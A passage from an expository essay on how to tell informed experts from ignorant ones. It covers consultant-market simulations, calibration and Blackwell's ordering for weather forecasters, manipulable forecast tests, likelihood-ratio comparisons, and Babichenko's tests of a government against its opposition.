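Ill-informed advice also paid better as it became more common, because the crossover then came at a lower α. A client can catch an ignorant consultant only by knowing at least as much, and clients learn from other consultants. Where most consultants know little, their clients know little too, so a consultant can easily stay one argument ahead of them and is less likely to be caught. Staab and Caminada worry that this encourages consultants to follow the crowd even when the crowd is ill-informed.

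### Losing reputation for keeping up

The results under the hindsight system depend on whether the number of new arguments per round is odd or even. The reason is what happens to the verdict of somebody who always knows the whole chain:

| New arguments a round | Latest argument at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Up-to-date verdict on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| two | A1, A3, A5, A7 | yes, yes, yes, yes |
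| three | A1, A4, A7, A10 | yes, no, yes, no |

With two new arguments a round, well-informed consultants never contradict each other or themselves. They lose points for their past verdicts only when a client's latest adviser was ill-informed and took the other side. This can easily happen if a client learns the chain up to A7 from a well-informed consultant and then visits an ill-informed one, who hurriedly buys everything up to A8. The ill-informed consultant then says no, and keeps saying no to clients until those who return to better advisers take points away for it. Well-informed consultants therefore did much better with even numbers of new arguments than with odd ones, and ill-informed consultants did much worse.

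With three new arguments a round, the best available answer changes every time. A client who gets up-to-date advice in two successive rounds will conclude that the earlier advice was bad. If the same consultant gave both pieces of advice, that consultant loses a point for staying up to date. Staab and Caminada acknowledge in *On the Profitability of Incompetence* that marking down old advice is unjustified if the client's present belief is the mistaken one.

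*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) finds a related problem in an economic model where consumers are rational. A consumer who is unsure how good a news source is will think better of it when its reports match what the consumer already expected, because a good source is more likely to report what is probably true. News firms that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everybody worse off. In the model, firms slant their reports less when consumers also get independent evidence about what happened, but the simulated clients never get such evidence.

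### What depends on the model

Staab and Caminada soon rebuilt the simulation. In *On the Profitability of Incompetence* they set the 2009 results aside because they had found more reasonable ways to calculate prices and reputations. It is easy to see why they wanted to. In the 2009 version, the cheapest consultant always has a cheapness of 1 and the most expensive a cheapness of 0, even if one charges 100 and the other 101. The new version divides the lowest price by the consultant's own, which gives 1 and 0.99. (It still rescales the combined scores before clients choose.)

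The 2009 reputation scores also favoured busy consultants. A consultant with 300 good reports and 200 bad ones scored 100 points and ranked above one with 90 good reports and no bad ones. The new version uses something close to the proportion of good reports, which puts the second consultant far ahead.

In the new version, faster information helps the ill-informed, whereas in the 2009 version the well-informed did better with three or four new arguments a round than with two. With eight a round, being well-informed was generally unprofitable, however little clients cared about price. Much of this comes from a new rule that prices can't exceed the cost of one argument. With 1,024 clients and 128 consultants, the average consultant sees eight clients a round and so earns at most eight units, which is what eight new arguments cost. In 2009, eight clients could bring in sixteen units, and keeping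 up never cost more than five. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how the speed of a field affects its consultants, and the figure of 0.45 has no meaning outside the 2009 model.

The pricing rule also means that a consultant who loses clients has to charge the remaining ones more to cover the same expenses, and so loses more clients. A real firm might cut its price to win them back. Staab and Caminada mention this, and also that a consultant could work hard for a while to build a reputation and then stop. Neither version allows such changes, because every consultant follows one strategy throughout.

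The single chain matters most for the hindsight system. New information about a pension fund usually confirms or adjusts the current view, but in the chain every new argument overturns it. If each new argument did not reverse the verdict, the difference between odd and even numbers would disappear. Staab and Caminada doubt that a branching framework would change their later results much. They may be right, since the later version has no hindsight system.

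The basic incentive doesn't depend on these details. Knowledge takes work to acquire, clients can't see it, and they can tell it is missing only if they have some themselves. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) reaches a similar result with a different model. Experts choose how much effort to make, the consumer can't observe that effort, and the consumer can collect several opinions. Price competition still conflicts with effort, and limiting price competition leaves people better off overall.

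### Reputation in other markets

Experiments with people partly support this. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) set up laboratory markets with four experts and four customers each. Each customer had a minor or a major problem but did not know which. The experts knew, and could save money by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem. They did this significantly more often when they set their own prices than when prices were fixed. Experts who had cheated offered lower prices in later rounds, and customers went back to them more readily than under fixed prices.

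Letting customers see everybody's past experiences did not reliably help. With this information, cheating on treatment was slightly less common when prices were fixed and slightly more common when they were not, but neither difference was significant. Unlike the pension fund's trustees, these customers could see afterwards whether the treatment had worked. The experts always knew the right treatment, so the experiment tests honesty under price competition, not what it takes to become informed.

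Evidence from car repairs is mixed. Mimra and colleagues describe a 2012 field experiment in which the economist Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to garages, sometimes posing as a possible regular customer and sometimes as somebody about to move away. Schneider found no sign that the prospect of repeat business made the garages more honest. But Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used a German motoring association's nationwide tests of garages and found less overcharging where competition was stronger, and more where garages had little concern for their reputation. Price competition is therefore not always bad for customers, and reputation seems to restrain some experts.

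Whether consultants can get away with only appearing informed may depend on what customers can find out later. In an experiment with experts and investors, Tergiman and Villeval (*The Way People Lie in Markets*, 2020) found that reputation made experts tell fewer lies that investors could detect afterwards, but had no effect on lies the experts could still deny. A thirty-year forecast is easy to deny, or at least to excuse. Caminada adds that consultants are safest sharing the general opinion of their field, because if it proves wrong they can say that nobody could have known. Little-known arguments then stay little known, since no consultant gains by repeating them.

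Caminada suggests that clients who know a little about part of the subject check what the consultant says about that part and treat it as a sample of the rest. For example, a trustee who once worked for a life insurer could read the pages on life expectancy. If those pages are careless, the pages on bond markets probably are too.

A consultant can defend against this by finding out what clients are likely to know. Caminada once read a magazine article on world affairs that began with the "Chinese saying" about living in interesting times. There is no such saying in Chinese, but most Western readers think there is, so the magazine ran little risk of being caught. Inventing an English proverb would have been much riskier. The trustees' check therefore works best if the consultants do not know which trustees used to work in insurance.

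## Track records in the case of two weather forecasters

The clients in those simulated markets never find out whether the pension fund can pay, so they have to rely on reputation. Weather forecasters can't hide their mistakes as easily, because everyone knows by evening whether it rained.

Suppose the chance of rain in a town is either 0.8 or 0.2 each day, with equal probability. Ada has instruments that show which it is, and she announces the figure every morning. Bo has no instruments and knows only that it rains on half of all days, so he always says 0.5. Ada is better informed, although neither of them can ever be certain whether it will rain.

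### Calibration

An assessor might start by checking whether each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that for every probability x the forecaster announces, it rains on a fraction x of the days with that forecast. Ada is calibrated, since it rains on 80 per cent of the days when she says 0.8 and on 20 per cent of the others. Bo is also calibrated, since he says 0.5 every day and it rains on half of all days. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster like Bo clearly useless to anybody who already knows how often it rains. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) adds that this weakness is most noticeable when people evaluate forecasts one at a time.

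A forecaster can also know a great deal and be badly calibrated. Suppose Ada exaggerates, saying 0.9 when the chance of rain is 0.8 and 0.1 when it is 0.2. Anyone who has followed her long enough can correct her figures, so they still contain her information. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, so lower scores are better. It is the sum of a calibration part, which measures how far the forecasts are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how much uncertainty remains after the forecasts have sorted the days into groups.

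| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ada when she exaggerates | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Bo | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) gives a more extreme example. One forecaster always says 50 per cent and is perfectly calibrated. The other is certain and right on 99 per cent of days. On the remaining days, the second forecaster says 49 per cent when the true probability is 51 per cent, or the reverse. Whatever decision people have to make, they do at least as well with the miscalibrated forecaster.

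### Blackwell's ordering

In 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is better than another for every purpose. In his ordering, one source ranks above another if the second can be reproduced by garbling the first, which means adding noise that does not depend on the state of the world.

Suppose Eli gets Ada's forecast by telephone, and on a random quarter of days a bad line makes him hear 0.8 as 0.2 or 0.2 as 0.8. When he hears 0.8, the chance of rain is ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.65. When he hears 0.2, it is 0.35. If Eli knows about the line, he announces 0.65 or 0.35 and is calibrated. His signal is a garbling of Ada's. Bo's is too, since anyone can turn a forecast into Bo's by ignoring it and saying 0.5. In Blackwell's ordering, X ranks at least as high as Y if Y's signal is a garbling of X's.

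DeGroot and Fienberg apply this to calibrated forecasters. Let ν_X(x) be the fraction of days on which X announces x. X is at least as refined as Y if there are probabilities h(y|x), which say how often to replace the forecast x with y, such that for every y:

- Σ h(y|x) ν_X(x) = ν_Y(y), where the sum runs over all of X's forecasts x;
- Σ h(y|x) x ν_X(x) = y ν_Y(y), with the same sum.

The first equation ensures that the replacement forecasts come up as often as Y's do, and the second ensures that they are calibrated. For Ada and Eli, h(0.65|0.8) is ¾ and h(0.65|0.2) is ¼. The first sum is then ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ½ = ½, the fraction of days on which Eli says 0.65. The second sum is 0.325, which equals 0.65 × ½, as required. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that, for calibrated forecasters, this relation is the same as Blackwell's.

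An assessor needs only the two frequency tables for this comparison. The upstream and pooled-status criteria required access to everything the agents had stored, but this comparison doesn't depend on what instruments Ada uses or how Eli gets his figures.

Blackwell's central result is that X ranks at least as high as Y exactly when people can expect to do at least as well with X's signal as with Y's in every decision problem. Somebody with Ada's forecast could roll dice to imitate the bad telephone line and then act as Eli's clients do, so her forecast is at least as useful as his. It is harder to prove the converse, that if no garbling turns X's signal into Y's, then Y's signal is better for some decision.

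A farmer can cover the hay for 3 euros, and loses 10 euros if it rains on uncovered hay. Covering the hay is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3. With Bo's forecasts, the farmer covers it every day and pays 3 euros. With Ada's, the farmer covers it when she says 0.8 and leaves it uncovered when she says 0.2, losing an average of 2 euros on those days, so the daily cost averages 2.50 euros. Eli's forecasts are no more useful to this farmer than Bo's, because even his lower figure is above 0.3. If covering the hay cost only 1 euro, the farmer would cover it every day whoever made the forecast, and Ada's forecasts would save nothing compared with Bo's. "At least as well in every decision problem" allows for such ties.

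The ordering meets the three conditions on a ranking. It is reflexive and transitive, and anyone who has all of Y's information and more can reproduce Y's signal by ignoring the extra information. A forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is always right ranks at the top, and one who always announces the long-run frequency, as Bo does, ranks at the bottom.

A forecaster can rank above another in this ordering without having all of the other's information. Suppose Ada's instruments miss some of the evidence about the weather, and Eli gets his 0.65 and 0.35 from a barometer whose errors are independent of hers. His frequency table is the same as before, so she still ranks above him. But when she says 0.8, the chance of rain is about 0.88 if he says 0.65 and about 0.68 if he says 0.35. A client who used both forecasts would therefore do better than with Ada's alone. DeGroot and Fienberg treat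 this as a separate question, which requires a joint record of what the two said on the same days. Averaging is not always the right way to combine two forecasts. If one forecaster is always certain and right and another always says 0.5, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, which are no longer calibrated.

### Unranked pairs and conflicting measures

Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked. Suppose signal S, like Ada's instruments, moves the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Signal T moves the forecast to 1, certain rain, with probability about 0.254, and to 0.33 otherwise. Forecasts from both signals average 0.5. Garbling mixes days with different forecasts, so each forecast it produces is an average of the original ones. Garbling S therefore cannot produce T's forecast of 1, because S's forecasts never exceed 0.8, and garbling T cannot produce S's forecast of 0.2, because T's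 forecasts never fall below 0.33.

Blackwell's result implies that each signal is better for some decision. The farmer with the hay prefers S, because T's forecasts are always above 0.3 and a farmer following them would cover the hay every day. The organiser of a village fête, who loses 9 euros by cancelling and 10 if it rains on the fête, should cancel only if the chance of rain is above 0.9. With S, the organiser never cancels and loses 5 euros on average. With T, the organiser cancels on the days when rain is certain, saving a euro each time, and the average loss falls to about 4.75 euros. S is better for people who should act once the chance of rain passes a threshold between 0.2 and about 0.59, and T is better for thresholds between about 0.59 and 1.

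One way to try to compare the forecasters is to use a single number for how much uncertainty a signal leaves. Two common choices are p(1−p), whose average is the Brier score for calibrated forecasters, and entropy, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is one bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

| Average uncertainty left | Signal S | Signal T |
|---|---|---|
| p(1−p) | 0.160 | 0.165 |
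| Entropy, in bits | 0.722 | 0.683 |

The average of p(1−p) favours S, and entropy favours T. Both measures are reasonable, but they give different weights to users who act at different probability thresholds. Averaging p(1−p) amounts to weighting every threshold equally, while entropy gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where T's certainty is valuable.

DeGroot and Fienberg show that when Blackwell's ordering ranks two calibrated forecasters, every strictly proper scoring rule ranks them the same way. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they announce what they really believe. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also concludes that a better informed forecaster achieves a better score, if "better informed" is defined by Blackwell's ordering. So when two proper scores rank two calibrated forecasters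 differently, it is a sign that neither forecaster is better informed for every purpose.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives another example, comparing a forecaster like Ada with one who says 0.5 on six days out of ten and is certain and right on the other four. Both are perfectly calibrated. Her rival has the better Brier score, 0.15 to her 0.16. Ada is slightly ahead under the spherical score, 0.1754 to 0.1757. This score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1−p)²), and the result is subtracted from 1 here so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

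Feng and colleagues use a separate number for each direction of the comparison. Their informativeness gap of X over Y is the most anyone could gain by following X instead of Y in any decision where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between rain and dry weather. Ada's gap over Bo is 0.3, and Bo's gap over Ada is zero. The gap of S over T is 0.13 and that of T over S is 0.10, so each is better to follow than the other in some decisions.

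The gap is also defined for miscalibrated forecasters, on the assumption that people take forecasts at face value. If Ada said 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, a trusting fête organiser would cancel half the time and lose 5.50 euros on average, compared with 5 euros using Bo's forecasts. An organiser who had studied her record would not make this mistake. Feng and colleagues compared four language models on weather and Bitcoin forecasts and found that most comparisons clearly favoured one model once they ignored very small gaps. They also found that several common recalibration methods often made forecasts less useful for decisions, even when calibration improved.

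### How a lone expert can pass without knowing anything

All this assumes the assessor knows the long-run frequencies. In practice the assessor has a finite list of forecasts and outcomes, and a forecaster who wants to look informed can choose forecasts to do well on the test.

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test of forecasters in 1982. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra later showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart conclude that calibration should not be used to identify expertise, because anyone can make the calibration part of the score as small as they like; expertise shows in the refinement part.

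Stricter tests have the same problem. According to *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), if a test uses only the daily forecasts and the outcomes, and passes every expert who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant expert can pass it too, whatever happens.

In the argument, the test is a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather by any method, including a random one. A forecaster who knew the method could pass by announcing the true chances, since the test passes true experts. So for every method, some way of forecasting passes. Under suitable conditions, the minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised way of forecasting passes with high probability against *every* method. A forecaster can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

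An assessor can escape by asking for more. As Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, report, there are good tests for an expert who has to state a complete theory on the first day, including what the forecast would be after every possible run of weather. Stewart's own solution is for assessors to start with beliefs of their own about the weather, update them every day and compete against the expert. The expert passes if two conditions hold:

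- the expert's forecasts end up giving what happened a higher probability than the assessor's do;
- the two sets of forecasts do not become nearly identical too quickly.

Without the second condition, an ignorant expert could pass the test by gambling until ahead and then copying the assessor forever. The condition also means that the test may fail a true expert when the assessor learns the true probabilities quickly, though the assessor hardly needs an expert in that case.

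### Why two experts are easier to test

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that the difficulty disappears when one of two experts knows the true probabilities. A simple test then identifies the informed expert to any desired precision in a fixed time.

Ada and Bo illustrate the reason. Suppose Bo is the only forecaster in town. Each day somebody draws the chance of rain, either 0.8 or 0.2, but to anyone who cannot see the draw, the weather is the same as tosses of a fair coin. Bo's forecast of 0.5 is the true probability for a fair coin, so a test that never fails true experts has to pass him. Ada then arrives and reports each draw before the weather is known. Her reports divide the days into two groups with different frequencies of rain, and his forecast of 0.5 is wrong for both.

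Feinberg and Stewart turn this into a test called cross-calibration. Ordinary calibration groups the days by what one forecaster said, while cross-calibration groups them by what all the forecasters said. When two forecasters repeatedly give the same two different probabilities, the actual frequency on those days can match at most one of them. On days when Ada says 0.8 and Bo says 0.5, it rains 80 per cent of the time, so Ada passes and Bo fails.

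A true expert is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the others do. If a true expert is also being tested, a false expert will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense. Even without a true expert, two ignorant experts can rarely both pass a slightly stricter version of the test, unless they coordinate their random choices and so act as one person. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test only compares experts with each other, so it gives no protection when all of them are ignorant.

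Bo could also wait for Ada's forecast and repeat it, and then no test could tell them apart. If she exaggerates, he might even outscore her by using Foster and Hart's method to announce how often it rained on past days when she gave the same forecast. His score would then approach hers without its calibration part, although everything he knows about today's weather comes from her. For a fair comparison, both must announce their forecasts at the same time. Repeating Ada's forecast from the day before wouldn't help Bo, because each day's chance of rain is independent of the last.

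### From axioms to a likelihood ratio

There are many ways to compare two records. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of experts*, ask what any sensible test for the better informed of two experts must satisfy, and settle on three properties:

- Anonymous: the verdict depends on what the experts forecast, not on who they are.
- Error-free: if one expert has the correct probabilities, the test will not name the other, though it may decline to name anyone.
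- Reasonable: if one expert gives some set of outcomes a positive probability and the other gives it zero, the test must favour the first expert in at least some of those cases.

The third property rules out tests that never name anyone, which would otherwise qualify because they are error-free. The three properties lead to a test based on the likelihood ratio. An expert's likelihood is the product of the probabilities the expert gave to each day's actual weather. The test names Ada if Bo's likelihood becomes vanishingly small compared with hers, and makes no decision if neither likelihood becomes vanishingly small compared with the other. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that any test with the three properties is essentially the same as this one.

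That version gives a single verdict after an infinite record. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) instead gives each expert a rank between 0 and 1 after every outcome. If f is Ada's likelihood so far and g is Bo's, her rank is f/(f + g) and his is g/(f + g).

Their revised properties require the rank to follow the ratio. Consider the runs of weather after which Ada's rank settles below 0.01. An error-free test can include a set of runs among these only if her forecasts make the set at most 1/99 as probable as Bo's forecasts do. If her forecasts make a set less than 1/99 as probable as his do, a reasonable test must put her rank below 0.01 on at least part of that set. The first requirement keeps her rank from being too low and the second keeps it from being too high, and the same holds for every other value.

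The forecaster who wins the test may still be wrong. If a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, and one forecaster always gives a 60 per cent chance of rain while the other always gives 10, the one who says 60 wins. A test of this kind also can't always reach a decision. If two forecasters disagree for a week and agree from then on, only that week's weather can distinguish them, and it might fit either one's forecasts.

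### Thirty-six days of weather

On each day when the more likely weather by Ada's forecast arrives, the ratio of her likelihood to Bo's grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. On each day when it doesn't, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In logarithms to base 2, the average change is

0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28 bits a day.

Odds of 1,000 to 1 are about 10 bits, so Ada will need roughly 36 days to reach them.

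Individual records vary a good deal. If 29 of the 36 days go Ada's way, the odds in her favour are about 1,350 to 1, but if 26 do, they are only about 21 to 1. After 36 days, her odds are at least 1,000 to 1 in about 57 per cent of cases, and Bo is still ahead in nearly 2 per cent.

Unlike many statistical tests, this one remains valid if the assessor checks the odds every evening and stops when they are high enough. If Bo's forecasts were the true probabilities, the likelihood ratio would behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that the chance of such winnings ever exceeding 1/α times the original stake is at most α, however long the game lasts. So if rain really were a coin toss, the chance that Ada's odds would ever exceed 1,000 to 1 would be at most one in a thousand. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*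 (2025) uses tests based on the same idea to compare two forecasters, one of whom has a more recent observation.

The likelihood ratio also ranks signals S and T, which Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked. For calibrated forecasters, the average gain in bits is the difference in entropy, here 0.722 − 0.683, or about 0.04 bits a day. A forecaster with signal T would therefore reach odds of 1,000 to 1 over one with signal S in about 255 days, although the farmer with the hay should still prefer S. Long odds show that the likelihood ratio can distinguish two forecasters, but the one it ranks lower may be better for a particular client, who should compare what they would have gained by following each.

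### When outcomes are few or late

The time needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If Ada could only distinguish chances of 0.55 and 0.45, her lead over Bo would grow by about 0.007 bits a day, and reaching 1,000 to 1 would take nearly four years. It also takes many outcomes to estimate how much more useful one forecaster is than the other. In Feng and colleagues' method, halving the error takes four times as many outcomes.

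Forecasts of rare events are harder to compare, because most days provide very little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the daily chance of a flood at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Each day without a flood favours the second forecaster by less than 1 per cent, while a flood favours the first by ten to one. It therefore takes about 250 days without a flood to outweigh a single flood.

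Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, analyses this problem for forecasts of extreme events, such as the loss that a bank should exceed on only 2.5 per cent of trading days. The effective sample size is the number of days on which losses exceed a forecast limit, and 250 trading days contain only about six. When there are too few such days, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better, because that forecaster does well on every day when losses stay within the limit. In 250-day records for seven stock indices, 18.4 per cent of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 per cent of those that favoured the more cautious model.

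A short record can also be unfair to a forecaster who is still learning. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that an expert may have the right kind of model but need data to estimate its parameters, so early forecasts may be poor and later ones very good. They therefore study verdicts based on the long run, though they accept that nobody can wait for an infinite record.

The pension fund's trustees can't wait thirty years either. Suppose one of their consultants puts the chance that the fund will last at 0.8 and the other puts it at 0.2. Either outcome will give a likelihood ratio of only 4 to 1. Five independent results in the same consultant's favour would raise it to 1,024 to 1, but collecting them one after another would take 150 years. Following five funds at once would be quicker but less informative, since one market crash could make them all fail.

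The trustees could ask both consultants for monthly forecasts of things that affect the fund, such as interest rates, bond prices and the number of pensioners who die. A few years of these forecasts might show who is better informed about the next month, but not whether the same person is better informed about the next thirty years. The consultants would also have to agree to state their opinions as numbers. If they won't, the trustees may still be able to judge them by their decisions, the kind of evidence that *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers.

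## Observed choices in the case of a government and its opposition

Politicians seldom state probabilities, so voters mostly judge them by their decisions and the results. Suppose a government considers one large project every year, such as a tunnel or a dam. If it rejects the project, it spends the money on road repairs, which always bring benefits of 2 billion euros. If it accepts, the benefits are 3 billion when the project is good and 1 billion when it is bad. The opposition recommends accepting or rejecting each project. Nobody finds out how a rejected project would have turned out, so an opposition that wanted it can keep saying it would have succeeded.

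In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Yakov Babichenko of the Technion in Israel asks whether an outsider can use the government's choices, their results and the opposition's recommendations to tell which side is better informed.

### Information that improves decisions

In the model, one side has all the other's information and more, so it ranks at least as high in Blackwell's ordering, but the voters don't know which side it is. That side has strict informational superiority if the extra information makes the best expected result it could achieve higher than the best the other side could achieve.

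Suppose half of all projects are good. A side that knows nothing more can expect 2 billion whatever it does. A side that can always tell good projects from bad would accept only the good ones and average 2.5 billion, so it is strictly superior. But if 90 per cent of projects were good, and a private report only moved the estimate to 85 or 95 per cent, accepting would be right either way, so the report would not make a side strictly superior. The options and the information may change from year to year, as long as the superior side's lead never falls below some fixed amount.

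### Honest politicians

Babichenko shows with an example that the record can reveal nothing even when both sides simply say what they think best. Northland and Southland each have three kinds of year, all equally common. The table gives each side's estimate of the chance that the project is good, and a side favours the project if its estimate is above 50 per cent.

| Northland: government / opposition | Southland: government / opposition | What voters see |
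|---|---|---|
| 40% / 0% | 40% / 40% | both sides reject |
| 40% / 80% | 40% / 60% | the government rejects, the opposition would accept |
| 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% | both sides accept, and 80% of these projects are good |

The opposition is better informed in Northland, where it can separate the projects that the government rates at 40 per cent into hopeless and promising ones. In Southland the government is better informed. Voters see the same record in both countries, but following the opposition in the years when the two sides disagree would have raised expected benefits to 2.6 billion in Northland and lowered them to 1.8 billion in Southland.

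An observer can sometimes tell from two sets of decisions which came from the more valuable information, whatever that information was. Caplin and Martin (2021) give a necessary and sufficient condition for this in *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*.

### A contest for selection

Babichenko then assumes that both sides care only about being selected. A scoring test gives each year a number that depends on the government's choice, the opposition's recommendation and the observed result. The test selects the government if the long-run average of these numbers is positive, the opposition if it is negative, and a side named in advance if it is exactly zero. Because only one side can be selected, the two play a zero-sum game, and the benefits to the public matter to them only through the score. The test identifies the better informed side if that side can guarantee its selection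 in the long run, whatever the other does.

Scoring tests are a natural class because they are nearly the only tests that meet two requirements. First, the verdict should depend only on how often each combination of choice, recommendation and result occurs. Second, if the verdict favours the government in both the odd years and the even years, it should also favour the government in all the years together.

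### Choosing at the same time

A scoring test works if both sides must commit simultaneously. The score is the observed result when the opposition's recommendation matches the government's choice, and minus that result when they differ. With n options, the penalty is the result divided by n − 1, because matching is harder. Ties go to the government. The government therefore tries to match the opposition, which tries to avoid being matched.

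Suppose the government and the opposition both know that a project is good, and the government accepts it with probability r. If the opposition recommends accepting, the expected score is 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2. If it recommends rejecting, the expected score is 2 − 5r. The government can protect itself against both recommendations only by choosing r = 2/5. For a bad project, the same calculation gives 3r − 2 and 2 − 3r, so the government needs r = 2/3.

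A government that cannot tell good projects from bad ones has to accept both with the same probability, and an opposition that can tell them apart will exploit this. The government's best policy is to accept two projects in five, which still loses it 0.4 points a year on average. The opposition can ensure this loss by recommending every bad project and only one good project in five. It has to know which projects are bad to give such bad advice, so the advice proves that it is well informed.

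If the government is the informed side and the opposition knows nothing about individual projects, the government can toss a fair coin every year. The average score is then zero, and the tie goes to the government.

Babichenko proves that this test works for any number of options and in a changing environment. The scores add up, so a side that can protect itself in each year's game can also protect itself over the whole sequence. The general argument follows the example. When both sides have the same information, the government breaks even only if it chooses each option with a probability inversely proportional to that option's expected result. Its safe strategy depends on which option is best, so a government that doesn't know this cannot follow it.

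A version for a finite number of years, T, selects the government if the total score is at least −T^(3/4). In the example with the well-informed opposition, this version would wrongly select the government about a third of the time after 100 projects, but less than 1 per cent of the time after 625.

### What the public pays

The test can reward a government for making bad decisions. Suppose everybody knows that one option yields 99 and the other yields 1. To break even, the government must choose the better option only once in a hundred times, and the public then receives an average of 1.98 instead of 99.

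The damage is sometimes smaller. In the example with the well-informed government, tossing a coin brings 2 billion a year out of a possible 2.5 billion. But the government could also win by accepting four good projects in five and no bad ones, which brings 2.4 billion, or by accepting one good project in five and every bad one, which brings 1.6 billion. It has no reason to prefer any of these strategies over the others. Babichenko judges a test by the worst outcome that rational play allows.

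With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test that identifies the better informed side can also guarantee more than half of what the government could achieve by deciding as well as possible. A government could guarantee half without any information by choosing at random.

Suppose the safe option yields 100 and the risky one yields either 1 or 1,000,000. If the chance of the million is 1 per cent, the risky option yields about 10,000 on average and the government should take it. If the chance is zero, the government should take the safe option. In any scoring test that works and avoids still worse decisions, the government takes the risky option with probability 1/(1 + L), where L is a non-negative expected penalty built into the score. Because L is an average over the possible results, it changes linearly with the chance of the million.

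To get more than half of the 10,000, the government must take the risky option at least about half the time, so L can't be much above 1. L can't be much higher when the chance is zero either, because a straight line that rose steeply between 1 per cent and zero would be negative at higher chances. The government therefore still takes the risky option at least about half the time when it is certain to yield 1, and the public gets at most about 51 instead of 100. More extreme numbers bring this limit as close to half as one likes.

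The figure of one half is a worst case, and it depends on where the scale of benefits starts. If a country's options all yield benefits between 101 and 103, it can lose at most 2 per cent by choosing wrongly. The theorem matters most where a wrong choice would lose nearly all the benefit.

### When one side answers the other

Oppositions usually respond to what a government has already announced, which makes the matching test useless. An opposition that hears the government's choice first can always recommend the other option and win without knowing anything. If the government hears the recommendation first, it can likewise always win by copying the opposition.

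Babichenko proves that no other scoring test works in general either, whichever side goes first. In a working test, the side that moves second could always hold the average at zero without any information, so ties would have to go to the side that moves first. The second side would then need a reply that wins points exactly when the first has picked the worse option, or exactly when it has picked the better one. But which option is better depends on both results, and the score can use only one of them. For example, a tunnel's 60 per cent success rate isn't enough to determine whether a dam would have been better.

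This obstacle disappears when road repairs are the alternative, because everybody knows that they yield 2 billion. If the opposition speaks first, a simple scoring test works. Rejecting a project scores zero. If the government accepts a project, the score is the amount by which the opposition's advice turned out wrong, which is negative if the advice was right. Ties go to the opposition. A government that can always tell good projects from bad ones should act as follows.

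| Opposition's advice | Project | Government's winning choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject | good | accept | +1 |
| reject | bad | reject | 0 |
| accept | good | reject | 0 |
| accept | bad | accept | +1 |

The government gains points whenever the advice is wrong, so it wins. If the opposition is better informed, it can give good advice every year. The government then cannot show that the advice was wrong, so the average cannot rise above zero, and the opposition wins the tie. But the table also shows how a well-informed government may have to prove its point. If the opposition recommends everything, the government builds only the bad projects, and the public gets 1.5 billion a year instead of 2.5 billion.

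If the government moves first, no scoring test works, even with a safe option. The government can reject every project, and then the opposition can never show that any of them was good. A working test cannot penalise rejection. If it did, and accepting could also bring a penalty, a government could lose to an opposition with the same information. But a working test must leave equals at zero, because otherwise a tiny advantage in information would not be enough to change the winner. If accepting never brought a penalty, an ignorant government could win by accepting everything. Since rejection must go unpenalised and ties go to the side that moves first, an ignorant government can win by rejecting everything.

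### Other kinds of test

The limit of one half applies only to scoring tests. When both sides choose at the same time, Babichenko shows that a test can identify the better informed side almost certainly and still give the public all the attainable benefits in the long run. The public applies the matching test only in years that are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), which become ever rarer. To make the government decide well in the other years, the public commits to a small chance of ignoring the matching test and instead selecting the government with a probability that rises with its results. This is more a proof of possibility than a practical proposal, because collecting 625 tested decisions at one project a year would take 390,625 years.

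A different argument applies to every test for which the game has an equilibrium, whether or not the test uses scores. If the government moves first and always makes the best decision it can, no such test can identify the better informed side in every case. Suppose half of all projects are good, and the government has a report on each that is right three times out of four. It accepts a project when the report is favourable. In one country, the opposition knows only what it can infer from the government's choices. In another, the opposition sees the same reports as the government and also learns for certain whether each project with an unfavourable report is good.

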